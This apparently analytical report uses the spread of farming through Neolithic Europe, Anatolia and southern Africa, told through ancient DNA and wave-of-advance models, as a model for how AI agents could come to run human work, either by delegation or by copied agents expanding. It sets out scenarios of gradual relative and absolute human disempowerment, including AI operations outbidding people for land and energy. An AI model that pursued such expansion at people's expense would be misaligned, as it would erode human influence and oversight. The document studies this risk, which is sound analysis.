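# Replacement by Expansion and Adoption: Two Models of How AI Agents Could Disempower Humans

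## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

Adoption and replacement by expansion are two routes by which a new way of life can spread through a region. In adoption, the people already living there take it up. In replacement by expansion, those who practise it multiply faster than their neighbours and fill the region, while few of the neighbours take it up. The distinction comes from the study of early farming, but it also bears on how AI agents might come to do most of the work that people and their organisations do now, and how much say people would have afterwards.

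About 8,600 years ago, farmers from the Aegean and western Anatolia began to spread into parts of Europe inhabited mainly by foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering. Archaeologists can see the change where grain, pottery and sheep bones lie in layers above the remains of wild game. For decades they disputed whether local people had learned to farm or farmers had moved in. Robinson (2010), in *Ancient DNA Indicates Farmers, not Just Farming, Spread West*, still described the question as controversial, with evidence on each side. Foragers had time to learn. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) note in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* that the two groups coexisted for thousands of years in some places.

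Demic diffusion, a term Albert Ammerman and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza coined in 1971, is the spread of farming by the growth and movement of farming populations. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of forest, so farming families grow and some of the children clear land a little further on. This repeats at each new edge without anyone having to plan a migration. Cultural diffusion is the spread of farming by foragers learning it or joining farming groups. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, point out that such learning may happen by choice or by force. The definition in *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, a study of Scandinavia, includes foragers who enter farming communities by having children with farmers as well as those who adopt the farmers' habits. The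 two processes can happen together, and Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza, who thought the spread was mainly demic, allowed for some learning.

Pots and seeds cannot separate the two processes, because both leave much the same things in the soil. A charred grain of wheat shows that somebody at the site had wheat, but not whether that person's grandparents had hunted deer in the same valley or grown wheat 300 kilometres to the south-east. Radiocarbon dates are not much better. Archaeologists plot the dates of the earliest farming sites against their distance from a presumed origin to get the front speed, the rate in kilometres a year at which the edge of the farming area advanced. But cultural diffusion can also move as a front, with one band of foragers taking up farming and the next band learning from it. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* describes this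 process as iterative conversion.

The cultural effect is the percentage of the front speed that is due to learning rather than to the growth and movement of farmers. If a front advances at 1 kilometre a year and would have advanced at 0.8 without learning, the cultural effect is 20%. Researchers can't observe the 0.8, so they have to estimate it with a model, and the estimate depends on how far they assume farmers moved.

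DNA helps show whether farming spread by learning or migration because people can learn to sow barley from a neighbour but inherit genes only from their parents. If the foragers of a valley learned to farm, bones from its first farming village should carry the same ancestry as those of earlier foragers there. If farmers moved in, the villagers should genetically resemble farmers from the place the newcomers left. A single skeleton can provide evidence of both diet and ancestry, as the biologist Christian Huber explains in Penn State's *Ancient DNA reveals farming spread through migration, locals slow to adopt it* (2025). Isotopes in the bone, variants of chemical elements whose proportions depend on diet, show whether the person relied on domesticated plants or animals, while the DNA shows where the person's ancestors came from. When newcomers' ancestry replaces most of a region's earlier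 ancestry, the change is called ancestry turnover. Geneticists have found it across most of Europe.

Ancestry is still not a direct record of behaviour. LaPolice and colleagues warn that farming can spread mainly by the growth of farming populations without causing a large turnover in ancestry. Suppose the advancing farmers absorb a few foragers at every stage, so that 5% of the ancestry in each new settlement is local. After twenty stages, the original farmers' share of the ancestry is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. Most of the ancestry at the far end would come from foragers, even though farmers and their children had carried farming the whole way. To identify the route, a geneticist therefore needs an estimate of how often foragers converted or married in, as well as the ancestry percentages.

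### One accounting office, two routes

The same question arises when AI takes over a kind of work. Suppose an accounting office has an owner, five staff and 400 clients.

In tool use, staff use AI but still make the operating decisions. For example, software reads the receipts, while a bookkeeper decides whether a client's new van is a business expense and when to call about a missing invoice. Small firms already work this way. *Three use cases for AI*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes a small firm that estimates a single system saves it 10 to 15 hours a week. It also describes a tool that extracts line items from receipts and codes them in the accounts.

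Or the owner may close the bookkeeping desk and give its work to AI agents, which chase invoices, classify payments, decide which discrepancies to query and file the quarterly return. This is delegation, in which an existing human organisation hands an activity to agents. The office keeps its name, clients and owner. Cherry Hill Advisory now offers external quality assessments by a team made up mainly of AI agents (Gaetano, *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*, 2026). The bookkeeping company Pilot has announced a system that it says can do the full scope of bookkeeping and financial reporting (Gaetano, *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant*, 2026). These are companies' descriptions of their own products, so they are better evidence of what firms want to sell than of how many decisions the agents make.

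In the remaining case, expansion, the office changes nothing, though it may have considered AI and turned it down. A new firm opens, staffed by copies of an agent that already keeps books in other towns. It charges half as much, and the clients leave one by one until the old office shuts, without anyone there having handed work over to AI. Expansion is conceivable because AI agents can be copied. Human expertise takes years of training, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, whereas a firm can replicate an AI system for the cost of the computing. Farmers, by comparison, needed about 25 years to produce the next generation of farmers.

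Delegation corresponds to a forager becoming a farmer, and the new firm corresponds to farmers arriving in the valley. Tool use corresponds more loosely to a forager who trades for a farmer's pot and keeps hunting. Tool use and delegation are both forms of adoption because the people already present take up the new thing.

### Agents, operating decisions and lineage

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses those steps itself. Many copies of it can run at once. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a system as an agent if a language model determines which actions it takes, in what order and how many, while the system is running. A payroll script that runs the same twelve steps every month is therefore not an agent, even if it saves a lot of labour.

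Definitions of an AI agent vary. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) declines to choose among existing definitions, but the 30 products in its catalogue had to show autonomy, pursue complex goals, act directly on their environment and have some generality. The thresholds were modest. For instance, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself and to write to a computer as well as read from it. The Index also uses words like "choose" as shorthand for a computational process, without implying intention or consciousness, and this report does the same. Neither paper lists copying as a criterion, but the definition here includes it because the comparison with farming depends on it.

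Human-run activity is work in which people make the operating decisions, with or without AI tools. Agent-run activity is work in which AI agents make them. In an accounting office, these decisions include how to classify a payment, which irregularities to investigate, and what to file. A business whose agents make these decisions is agent-run even if a human owns it and sets the fees. Professional responsibility doesn't change the classification either. CA Magazine's *Why AI is starting to add up* compares an accountant who relies on agents to someone in a self-steering car, who is still the driver. That may well be right about who answers for a mistake, but it doesn't settle who made the decision.

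The software alone also doesn't determine whether an activity is human-run or agent-run. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treats the grade as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. The same agent could therefore be a tool in one office and run the work in another. Work is clearly human-run when the user is an operator and clearly agent-run when the user is an observer. When the user is an approver, a fair test is whether the review regularly changes what happens. Someone who passes forty tax returns in an hour based on a summary line is hardly deciding anything, while someone who reopens every fifth return is. A right to intervene may also give people less control than it appears to, since agents act on their own and, according to the *International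 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

A New York startup called Numica is close to this line. It buys small accounting practices from owners who want to retire, keeps the staff and clients, and moves the work onto its software. Gioino (2026), in *Meet the AI company retiring your CPA*, reports that it had bought seven by early November 2026. The software codes transactions, builds the balance sheet and prepares tax filings, and the chief executive says it handles roughly 75% of the practices' workflows in the first year. The staff accountants review its output and handle unusual cases, and a certified public accountant has to approve and sign the finished work. The software does most of the steps, but the practices may still be human-run if we count operating decisions instead. That depends on how often the accountants overrule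 the software, which the 75% figure does not measure.

The last term, lineage, is the AI counterpart of ancestry in the farming case. It describes whether agent-run activity began as work that people did and then delegated, or grew from copies of earlier agents. Two towns could have identical agents keeping identical books and differ only in lineage.

The lineage of work does not depend on who buys the business. Skyfall AI has bought three businesses and put its system Steve-001 in charge of them, as Stanciuc reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026). People built and sold these businesses, so the work that came with them has a delegated lineage, even though an AI company acquiring firms looks like a newcomer taking territory. Work added after the sale is harder to classify. One of the three businesses has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while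 another is still 3% below its level at purchase. If revenue is a rough guide to the volume of work, more than half of the growing business's current work was never done by people. A geneticist would trace all of it to the original stock, because the children of a forager who took up farming keep their forager ancestry. For AI, it makes more sense to count the added work as grown from copies. Otherwise one small handover could give a delegated lineage to any amount of later growth, and the term would no longer distinguish work people gave up from work that grew up beside them.

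### Influence, wealth and survival

Neither route is good or bad for people by definition. Human influence, the degree to which what people want changes what happens, is the most important measure here for comparing what each route leaves them with. It differs from being well off, though the two are easy to confuse. Kulveit and colleagues, who argue more broadly that people could lose influence step by step without any sudden takeover, give cases that show the difference.

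Wealth without influence is the most familiar case. A rentier state lives on oil revenue or similar income, so it has little need to tax its citizens. It can hand out money to keep the loyalty of those it depends on, and it has less reason to listen to everyone else. A citizen there can be rich and have almost no say in government. Cattle on an industrial farm are an example of comfort without influence, because they get food and shelter from a system they neither understand nor affect. Cultures can also survive without much influence. Many Indigenous cultures of North America are alive and in some ways more productive than ever, with new art, wider circulation of traditional knowledge and stronger ties between tribes, but they remain marginal within the modern states around them.

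Disempowerment is the loss of influence, and it has two degrees. In relative disempowerment, humans' share of influence falls, though their means may grow. Suppose people direct 90 of the 100 units of spending in an economy, and decades later direct 200 out of 2,000. They can buy more than twice as much as before, but their share has dropped from 90% to 10%. In absolute disempowerment, humans also lose the means to meet their own needs, for example because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. The definition refers to means because needs can be met by someone else, as with the cattle, which are fed but don't control whether they eat.

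Total output and the agents' share of it do not show which route a society has taken. Imagine two towns that each needed 100 units of accounting work a year and a decade later each get through 1,000, with agents doing 950. In the first town, the old offices delegated their work to agents and then took on more business. In the second, new firms with copied agents won the customers, and the old offices still do the remaining 50 units. The old owners in the first town still hold the client contracts. They can change the agents' instructions, or even take work back if someone remembers how to do it. In the second town, the old owners have no such control, and any human influence over the 950 units has to come through the owners of the new firms, customers who can leave, or the law.

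That does not make the first town safer. Its owners may be unable to overrule their agents without losing business to a competitor, and the new firms in the second town might belong to the residents' own pension fund. The certain difference is that delegation needs somebody's consent each time. An owner who refuses keeps that desk human-run for as long as the office has clients, but expansion can continue even if every existing office refuses. A law that made firms consult their staff before handing a department to agents would slow delegation, but it would not affect a firm that never had a human-run department to hand over.

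## How ancient DNA showed that farmers replaced foragers in Europe

The first strong numerical argument that farmers had moved across Europe came from the speed at which farming spread, long before anyone could read DNA from ancient bones. In 1971 Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza used radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites to estimate that farming had advanced at a fairly steady rate of about 1 kilometre a year. According to *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, archaeologists were then turning against explanations that relied on outside influence, and the proposal that farmers had migrated met a good deal of criticism.

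### The wave of advance

To explain the steady speed, Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza borrowed a model from population biology. The number of farmers at any place changes for two reasons: births exceed deaths while there is spare land, and people move short distances in random directions. In symbols:

∂N/∂t = rN(1 − N/K) + D∇²N

N is the number of farmers per square kilometre, and the left-hand side is how fast that number changes. The growth rate on nearly empty land is r, so r = 0.03 means 3% a year. K is the carrying capacity, the greatest density the land can support, and growth slows as N approaches it. D is the diffusivity, in square kilometres a year, which measures how quickly random moves spread people out. If everyone moves λ kilometres in a random direction every τ years, then D = λ²/(4τ). The last term is arrivals minus departures.

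A population that starts in one corner and follows this equation spreads as a front, and once the front is well away from its origin its speed settles at

v = 2√(rD)

The speed is constant because all the net growth happens near the edge. Behind it, the land is full and births balance deaths. The population at the edge is always thin and has empty land in front of it, so the conditions that drive the advance don't change over time. Carrying capacity is not in the formula because the population at the edge is far below it. Because the formula takes a square root, growth or diffusivity must be four times as high for the front to move twice as fast.

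Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, use anthropological studies to put growth at 0.029 to 0.035 a year, mobility at 900 to 2,200 square kilometres per generation, and a generation at 29 to 35 years. The midpoints are r = 0.032, mobility of 1,550 square kilometres (equivalent to everyone moving about 39 kilometres once a generation), and a generation of 32 years. These give D = 1,550/(4 × 32), or about 12.1, so the formula gives v = 2√(0.032 × 12.1), or about 1.24 kilometres a year.

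That is a little too fast, because the simple formula lets people start moving as soon as they are born, whereas children stay with their parents until they grow up. Dividing by 1 + rT/2, where T is the length of a generation, corrects for this delay and lowers the speed to about 0.82 kilometres a year. Over the full ranges, Pinhasi and his co-authors obtained 0.6 to 1.1. They also measured the real front again, using 735 sites, and found 0.6 to 1.3. This agreement is some evidence for the model, because the values for growth and movement did not come from the archaeological dates. Not every published example has this independence. In *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic*, Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues use r = 0.02 and chose D = 12.5 to produce a speed of exactly 1 kilometre a year.

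Speeds varied widely around the average. Davison's team cites 4 to 6 kilometres a year along the Danube and Rhine and about 10 along Mediterranean coasts. To get those speeds by changing only D in the formula, they would have had to make it 16 to 100 times as high, so they added a preference for moving along water. Even with these faster stretches, farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe.

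A match between the predicted and observed speeds doesn't prove that farmers moved, because farming could also advance as a front if foragers learned it. Davison and co-workers note that almost the same equations describe this process, with r and D standing for how readily foragers convert and how far the knowledge travels. In 1961, ten years before the wave-of-advance work, the anthropologist Edmonson estimated a speed of 1.9 kilometres a year over a larger area and assumed that it measured cultural diffusion. Pinhasi and colleagues replied that nobody had built a model of learning that predicted the observed speed. They also thought farming would have spread faster by imitation, as pottery had. Their argument was reasonable in 2005, but it relied partly on the lack of a model that nobody had yet tried to build.

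### From blood groups to whole genomes

Genetics offered a separate test, but the conclusions drawn from it kept changing for thirty years. In 1978 geneticists mapped blood groups and other proteins in living Europeans and found a gradient from the south-east to the north-west, much like the map of farming dates. Many took this as support for demic diffusion, but such a gradient can arise in several ways, and its presence in living people doesn't show when it formed.

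When researchers could study DNA directly, opinion moved away from migration. Some studies of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, put the contribution of Near Eastern farmers to living Europeans at about 20%. A study of the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, put it at 22%, but another team analysed the same data by a different method and got 50% to 65%. Despite this disagreement, geneticists in the early 2000s widely accepted that learning had mattered more than migration, according to *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*.

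All these studies tried to infer what happened 8,000 years ago from people alive today. DNA from the farmers themselves removed most of the guesswork. According to Tsoupas and colleagues, the decisive change came when Bramanti and others compared central Europe's foragers with its first farmers and found large genetic differences. Haak, Balanovsky and colleagues (2010), in *Ancient DNA from European Early Neolithic Farmers Reveals Their Near Eastern Affinities*, then examined a graveyard at Derenburg in central Germany that belonged to the Linear Pottery culture, the first farming culture of central Europe. They obtained usable mitochondrial sequences from 22 of the people buried there.

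The team pooled these with other Linear Pottery burials, for a total of 42 people, and searched for the same sequences in about 18,000 living people from 36 regions. Eleven of the farmers' 25 sequence types turned up almost everywhere, so they were of little use for tracing the farmers' origins. Ten were less widespread. Some of their matches were in central and south-eastern Europe, near where the Linear Pottery culture arose, but most of the rest were in Turkey, Syria, Iraq, Iran and the Caucasus. The farmers differed even more sharply from local foragers. About 62% of the foragers sampled carried one of three related maternal lineages, U4, U5a and U5b, compared with one of the 42 farmers. About one farmer in seven carried another lineage, N1a, which none of the sampled foragers had.

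Two years later, *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe* (Fu, Rudan and colleagues, 2012) described the ancient evidence as supporting a migration that largely replaced the foragers. But mitochondrial DNA traces only the maternal line, so it could miss forager men who joined farming villages. Whole genomes include ancestry from men as well, and in 2015 Mathieson and others used them to estimate that early farmers in Germany, Hungary and Spain had more than 90% Anatolian ancestry. Ancient genomes also showed that much of the ancestry that studies of modern DNA had attributed to Europe's original foragers had arrived with later migrations, after farming was established.

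Such percentages still don't measure how many foragers converted. Isern, Fort and de Rioja (2017), in *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, came closer to a count by tracking one maternal lineage, K, in 513 Neolithic individuals. Early farmers often carried K and European foragers almost never did, so each forager who joined a farming community slightly lowered K's frequency there. K became less common with distance from Syria. The team simulated the spread of farming with different amounts of learning and intermarriage between farmers and foragers, and the simulations best matched the observed decline when about 2% of farmers took part in either.

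### How few foragers converted

In August 2025 LaPolice and colleagues made a similar estimate from whole genomes. They began with equations for three groups living along a 3,000-kilometre line: farmers of farmer ancestry, foragers, and farmers of forager ancestry, who are converts to farming and their descendants. Keeping the converts separate allows the model to track the spread of farming separately from the spread of farmers' genes. At the start, farmers occupy the first 200 kilometres and foragers occupy the rest at a twentieth of the farmers' density. All three groups move and multiply as in the wave-of-advance model, and some foragers convert to farming.

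The learning rate, f, sets how many foragers convert to farming. At the leading edge, where there are very few farmers, f is the number of foragers each farmer converts in a year. Where farmers are the great majority, it is the proportion of the remaining foragers who convert in a year. The equations alone put a ceiling of about 0.004 a year on f. At or above that rate, farmer ancestry averaged less than half after the transition, but ancient genomes put it above 75% across Europe.

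The equations treat a population as a smooth density and allow no mating between groups. The team therefore built an agent-based simulation, which follows individual people. Each person has an age, a location, a way of life and a pair of chromosomes with 247 markers on each. Farmers start with one version of every marker and foragers with the other. Reproduction mixes these versions, so the researchers could use the markers to trace any descendant's ancestry. Every year people move, look for a mate within 10 kilometres and face a risk of death that rises with crowding. A forager becomes a farmer with a probability equal to f times the local share of farmers, and the child of a farmer and a forager becomes a farmer.

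The researchers first set people's typical yearly step to 5 kilometres in each direction, which reproduced the observed front speed of about 1 kilometre a year. They then varied the learning rate and compared the results with the genomes of 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. They had left out anyone with more than 5% ancestry from the Eurasian steppe, which reached most of Europe in a later migration.

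In these 618 people, farmer ancestry falls by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 kilometres from the origin of farming. The simulation gives no decline when there is no learning or mating between groups, because farmers replace everyone, and a much steeper decline when there is a lot of learning. The observed slope fitted a learning rate of about 0.001 a year, which means that at the front about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year. At that rate, leaving aside births and deaths, half of the foragers surrounded by farmers would still have been foragers after almost 700 years.

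The estimate stayed between about 0.0007 and 0.0013 when the team changed the map, the death rates, the routes and the age of the skeletons. Each version's margin of error is far narrower than that range. With a plain square as the map, the estimate is 0.00079 to 0.00081, and with Europe's coastline it is 0.00100 to 0.00102, so the two don't overlap. It is safer to read the result as about one in a thousand than to trust the later digits.

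Mating between the groups was also rare, at less than 3% of matings. Intermarriage and learning leave the same gradient in the genes, so researchers can't determine from the data how much there was of each. LaPolice and the other researchers estimated each rate by assuming the other was zero. Both figures are therefore upper limits, and the more there was of one, the less there could have been of the other.

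The cultural effect, the share of the front's speed due to learning, was estimated at about 0.5%. Estimates based on speed alone had been as high as 40%. If a front takes 3,000 years to cross 3,000 kilometres, an effect of 0.5% means that learning brought farming to the far end about 15 years sooner. The European case is, on these figures, very close to pure replacement by expansion.

### Why speed and ancestry can mislead

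The simulations also support two more general conclusions, and both concern what an observer can infer from the outside.

The front's speed is weak evidence of how much learning took place. In the simulations, changing the learning rate within realistic limits hardly altered the speed. The wave-of-advance formula shows roughly why. If the number of farmers at the edge grows by 3% a year through births, a learning rate of 0.001 adds another 0.1 percentage points. Speed depends on the square root of growth, so the front moves less than 2% faster. Even ten times as much learning would account for only about 13% of the speed, and nobody can measure a prehistoric front that precisely. Likewise, rapid growth in agent-run activity wouldn't by itself show how much of it organisations delegated.

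Ancestry is much more sensitive to learning. When the learning rate exceeded 0.003 a year, farmer ancestry ended below 50% across most of the simulated landscape. Converts join while the valley is still nearly empty, so their children help to fill it. Their genetic contribution compounds from one settlement to the next, as in the earlier example of 5% local ancestry at each stage.

Across the wide range of learning rates between these two thresholds, roughly 0.005 to 0.1 a year, the cultural effect stays below 50% but most local ancestry survives. A geneticist who looked only at ancestry would conclude that local people had learned farming from their neighbours, even though the farmers' own population growth and movement would account for most of the speed of the spread. LaPolice's team raises this possibility for south-west Asia, where farming spread without a large genetic change.

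At a learning rate of 0.05, in the upper part of that range, each farmer at the front converts a forager about every 20 years, while growth of 3% a year adds one farmer for each existing farmer about every 33 years. More of the new farmers at the front would therefore be converts than children of farmers. The spread still counts as mainly demic, because without any learning the front would have moved at more than half its actual speed. This classification is based on speed, so a mainly demic spread can still include many conversions. Replacement by expansion, in which few of the existing population convert, requires both a low learning rate and a low cultural effect. Neolithic Europe meets both conditions, since its estimated learning rate is well below this range.

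### Slow regions and later mixing

A continental average could still hide regions where foragers took up farming. In *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions*, Fort (2015) looked for them by mapping how fast farming spread locally, based on the dates of 918 sites. Fort then calculated the speeds that three processes could produce, using records of how far pre-industrial farmers moved and how some foragers learned from farming neighbours.

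| Process | Predicted front speed, km a year |
|---|---|
| Farmers multiply and move; no foragers learn | 0.68–1.48 |
| Farmers multiply and move; some foragers learn | 0.68–3.04 |
| Foragers learn; no farmers move in | 0.03–0.66 |

In northern Europe, the Alps and an area west of the Black Sea, farming advanced at less than 0.66 kilometres a year. Fort concluded that it spread there by cultural diffusion, the only process that gives speeds that low. Some archaeologists had already argued for local adoption in these regions because settlements and culture there showed continuity with the foraging period. Where the front moved at 0.68 to 1.36 kilometres a year, as in parts of the Balkans and central Europe, farmers' growth and movement must have accounted for at least half the speed. At higher speeds, either this process or cultural diffusion could have dominated.

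The slowdown is well established. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions*, which uses 902 dates, also shows the front slowing towards the Atlantic coast. The cause of the slowdown is less certain, because Fort's lower limit of 0.68 depends on how fast farmers multiplied and how far they moved. Farmers in a cold region with poorly adapted crops may have multiplied more slowly and moved shorter distances. If growth drops from 3% to 1% a year, the simple formula predicts a front about 40% slower even without learning. Fort acknowledged this possibility and called the conclusions preliminary until someone could measure growth and movement for the Neolithic itself.

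Fort later tested the point in Scandinavia with Pareta and Sørensen. Farming spread there at 0.44 to 0.66 kilometres a year, a speed the 2015 method would have classed as cultural. The team estimated population growth from the number of dated farming sites and got 0.7% to 1.9% a year, well below the rates assumed for the rest of Europe. With growth that slow, farmers who multiplied and moved could account for the observed speed by themselves. Learning contributed less than half the speed under four of the five patterns of movement they tried. Under the fifth it could reach 54%, but only with extreme values for all the other parameters.

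This weakens the 2015 result for the north. The same objection applies to the Alps and the area west of the Black Sea, but growth rates there may have been different, so the question remains open for those areas. LaPolice's team estimated a slightly lower learning rate north of latitude 45° (about 0.0009 a year) than south of it (about 0.0012). Fort's map would suggest the opposite, though dividing the whole continent in two is too coarse to show what happened in a few Alpine valleys. In the team's simulations, a slower farming front also left more forager ancestry behind. Northern farmers' higher forager ancestry could therefore have come partly from a longer period of contact, even if northern foragers were no more willing to take up farming.

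Also in August 2025, Tsoupas's team asked whether the rate of mixing between foragers and farmers changed after the farmers arrived. They used 67 high-quality genomes, 16 from foragers and 51 from farmers, from sites between north-western Anatolia and central Europe. Their simulation divided the region into squares 100 kilometres wide, each of which could hold both groups. They compared six scenarios in which the rate of mixing stayed the same or changed with time and distance. The most probable of the six, at 77%, was the one in which mixing increased in each place after farmers reached it.

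At first, farmers and foragers hardly mixed. Later, about 5% of contacts between them led to mixing, and at most about 10% did. The central estimate is that this increase took about 1,750 years, but it could have taken anywhere from 50 to 3,400. The researchers assumed a smooth rise for simplicity, so mixing may actually have increased in bursts, perhaps after the crisis about 7,000 years ago, when people abandoned many farming settlements in central Europe.

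This finding is compatible with the low overall rate of conversion. When LaPolice and the other modellers grouped the skeletons by period, the estimated learning rate rose from 0.0007 for the Early Neolithic to 0.0013 for the Late Neolithic. They attribute the rise to mixing with surviving foragers after the main expansion. In a few places this mixing was extensive. At Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany, some late farmers had as much as 85% forager ancestry. Farmers brought farming to most places, and some of the foragers who still lived nearby joined them over the following centuries.

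The Danube study found no difference between the south-eastern and north-western parts of the route, but it had little power to detect one. Its oldest farmer genomes come mostly from near Anatolia and its youngest from central Europe, so the effects of time and place are hard to separate. The study therefore can't rule out the regional differences on Fort's map.

### What ancestry cannot show

Ancestry percentages show that forager lineages became a small minority, but not how this happened. Foragers may have been killed, died of new diseases, moved away, had fewer surviving children or been outnumbered, and any of these could have left the same percentages in the farmers' DNA.

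Foragers could have become a small minority even if none of them died early, because farming supports more people on the same land. LaPolice's simulation allows 0.064 foragers or 1.28 farmers per square kilometre, so 10,000 square kilometres could support 640 foragers or 12,800 farmers. If the farmers reached that number and all 640 foragers survived in the same area, foragers would make up less than 5% of the combined population. Some areas may also have had few foragers to begin with. Archaeologists have surveyed Greece and Italy intensively but have found very few sites from the last foragers before farming, as Pinhasi and his co-authors note.

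The models can't establish what the farmers' arrival did to foragers, because the researchers had to decide in advance how the groups affected each other. LaPolice's simulation assumes that the groups competed for land, so farmers count fully towards the crowding that foragers experience. As farmers multiply, the foragers' death rate rises and their numbers fall. The Danube study instead estimated the competition along the northern part of its route at only about 20% of the maximum, as if the two groups shared a fifth of their resources. Low competition helped the model reproduce the long periods in which both groups lived in the same region. Both simulations are consistent with a large influx of farmers and little early mixing, but they differ considerably on how the farmers' arrival affected foragers.

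Archaeologists have found massacre sites and mass graves from the crisis in central Europe's early farming communities. Ancestry percentages can't show how much of this violence farmers directed at foragers, or whether it was common enough to affect the size of either population. Robinson, summarising the Derenburg results, thought that the foragers probably mingled with the farmers and did not die out. The later rise in forager ancestry confirms that some foragers survived for a long time, but it doesn't show what proportion did.

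DNA also doesn't show why so few foragers took up farming. The learning rate doesn't distinguish foragers who chose to farm from those who were forced to. A low rate could mean that foragers looked at farming and preferred what they had, or that farmers kept them off the best soil. Tsoupas's team suggests that early farmers settled quickly on land that suited their crops, often away from the places foragers used, and that the two groups may not have met very often for many generations.

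## Where people took up farming or herding without being replaced

Foragers contributed little to the ancestry of Europe's first farmers, but in some other regions many foragers became farmers or herders. Some of the best genetic evidence comes from central Anatolia, the plateau in the middle of modern Turkey, where people were farming about 10,000 years ago, long before farming reached Europe.

### Anatolia

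*Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* (Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez et al., 2019) compared a forager who lived at Pınarbaşı about 15,000 years ago with five early farmers from Boncuklu, in the same region. It estimated that the farmers drew 89.7% of their ancestry from a population like the forager's, with a standard error of 3.9 points. The rest resembled the ancestry of early farmers in Iran. Farmers in Anatolia about 2,000 years later drew 78.7% of their ancestry from these first farmers.

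The team describes this as 80–90% continuity, but the second figure measures continuity with the first farmers, not with the foragers. Multiplying the two figures gives a forager share of about 71% among the later farmers.

*Out-of-Anatolia* (Koptekin et al., 2025) gives a lower estimate of the first farmers' local ancestry, about 65%, with the other 35% from Upper Mesopotamia, the land around the upper Tigris and Euphrates. The estimates probably differ because the studies used different populations to represent the newcomers. If the newcomers already resembled the locals genetically, it would take more of them to produce the same genetic change. They could also have arrived at any time between about 15,000 and 10,000 years ago, so some may have come before anyone in the region farmed. In both estimates most of the ancestry was local, whereas across Europe farmer ancestry was above 75%.

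Further west, local people took up parts of the new way of life without detectable mixing. At Girmeler, in south-west Anatolia, excavators found a lime-plastered floor, hearths, sickle blades and wheat, which suggest contact with early villages in central Anatolia. One person from the site, who lived about 9,700 years ago, had almost the same ancestry as the Pınarbaşı forager from five thousand years earlier and no detectable Upper Mesopotamian ancestry. The genetic evidence is a single genome from poorly preserved DNA, and the finds suggest settled life with some Neolithic habits rather than full-scale farming.

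Full farming villages spread through western Anatolia about 9,000 years ago, after people had moved in from the east. In most of the villages that Koptekin and colleagues could model, local foragers contributed 28% to 53% of the ancestry. One person at the village of Aktopraklık, about 8,600 years ago, had an entirely local genetic profile, so at least some locals seem to have joined village life without first mixing with the newcomers. Nobody in the sample from after about 8,500 years ago had that profile, so the locals had either merged with the newcomers or disappeared as a separate group.

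The team also tested whether villages with similar customs had similar ancestry. They recorded which of 58 traits, including burial practices, building styles and pottery, were present at 16 Neolithic sites. Nearby villages had more similar customs (the correlation between cultural and geographical distance was 0.49). Once they allowed for geography, genetic similarity explained none of the cultural similarity (correlation −0.03). Customs evidently passed between villages without large movements of people. But the people at these sites already lived in Neolithic villages, so the test is better evidence of how villagers copied one another than of how foragers became farmers.

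### Southern Africa

Sheep and cattle reached southern Africa about 2,000 years ago, and some groups there became herders without growing crops. In *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition*, Jerardino, Fort and colleagues (2014) used 17 dates from 13 sites to estimate that herding spread at 2.4 kilometres a year (range 1.4 to 3.3), about twice as fast as farming spread in Europe. They attributed most of this speed to foragers learning to herd.

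That conclusion depended on how many foragers each herder converted. Southern Africa offered no direct evidence, so the team used figures from twentieth-century Paraguay, where a German landholder had persuaded a small group of Ache foragers to live on his ranch and herd. He had arrived alone and the group probably had 6 to 15 members, so the team counted 6 to 15 converts per herder in a generation. Data from a second ranch gave 5.5 to 10.9. The learning rate estimated for Neolithic Europe is about 0.03 converts per farmer in a generation. Even the lowest Paraguayan figure is more than 150 times as high, and a modern landowner is a doubtful proxy for a family arriving with a few sheep.

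They also estimated how far herders moved, using 4,483 records from herding populations of the distance between a parent's birthplace and a child's. About two-thirds of these distances were around half a kilometre, while 5% were around 95 kilometres. Under the simple wave-of-advance formula, herders who moved twice as far as those in the records would spread twice as fast, even if they converted nobody to herding. The first herders may have moved farther because they were entering country with no other herds, but there is no direct record of their movements.

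The same method had also attributed a much larger role to learning in Europe than LaPolice and colleagues found when they accounted for ancestry, so we can't conclude from the speed of herding's spread alone that foragers adopted it.

Later genetic work shows that migrants did bring herding to southern Africa. *Male-biased migration from East Africa introduced pastoralism into southern Africa* (Vicente, Lankheet and colleagues, 2021) compared 162 people from the area of South Africa where the Hessequa herders once lived with other southern African groups. The Nama, who are herders, had 7% to 8% East African ancestry, and the Hessequa descendants had 1% to 3%. In both groups, this ancestry was less than half as common on the X chromosome as on the other chromosomes compared. Men pass their X chromosome only to daughters, so this pattern suggests most of the migrants were men.

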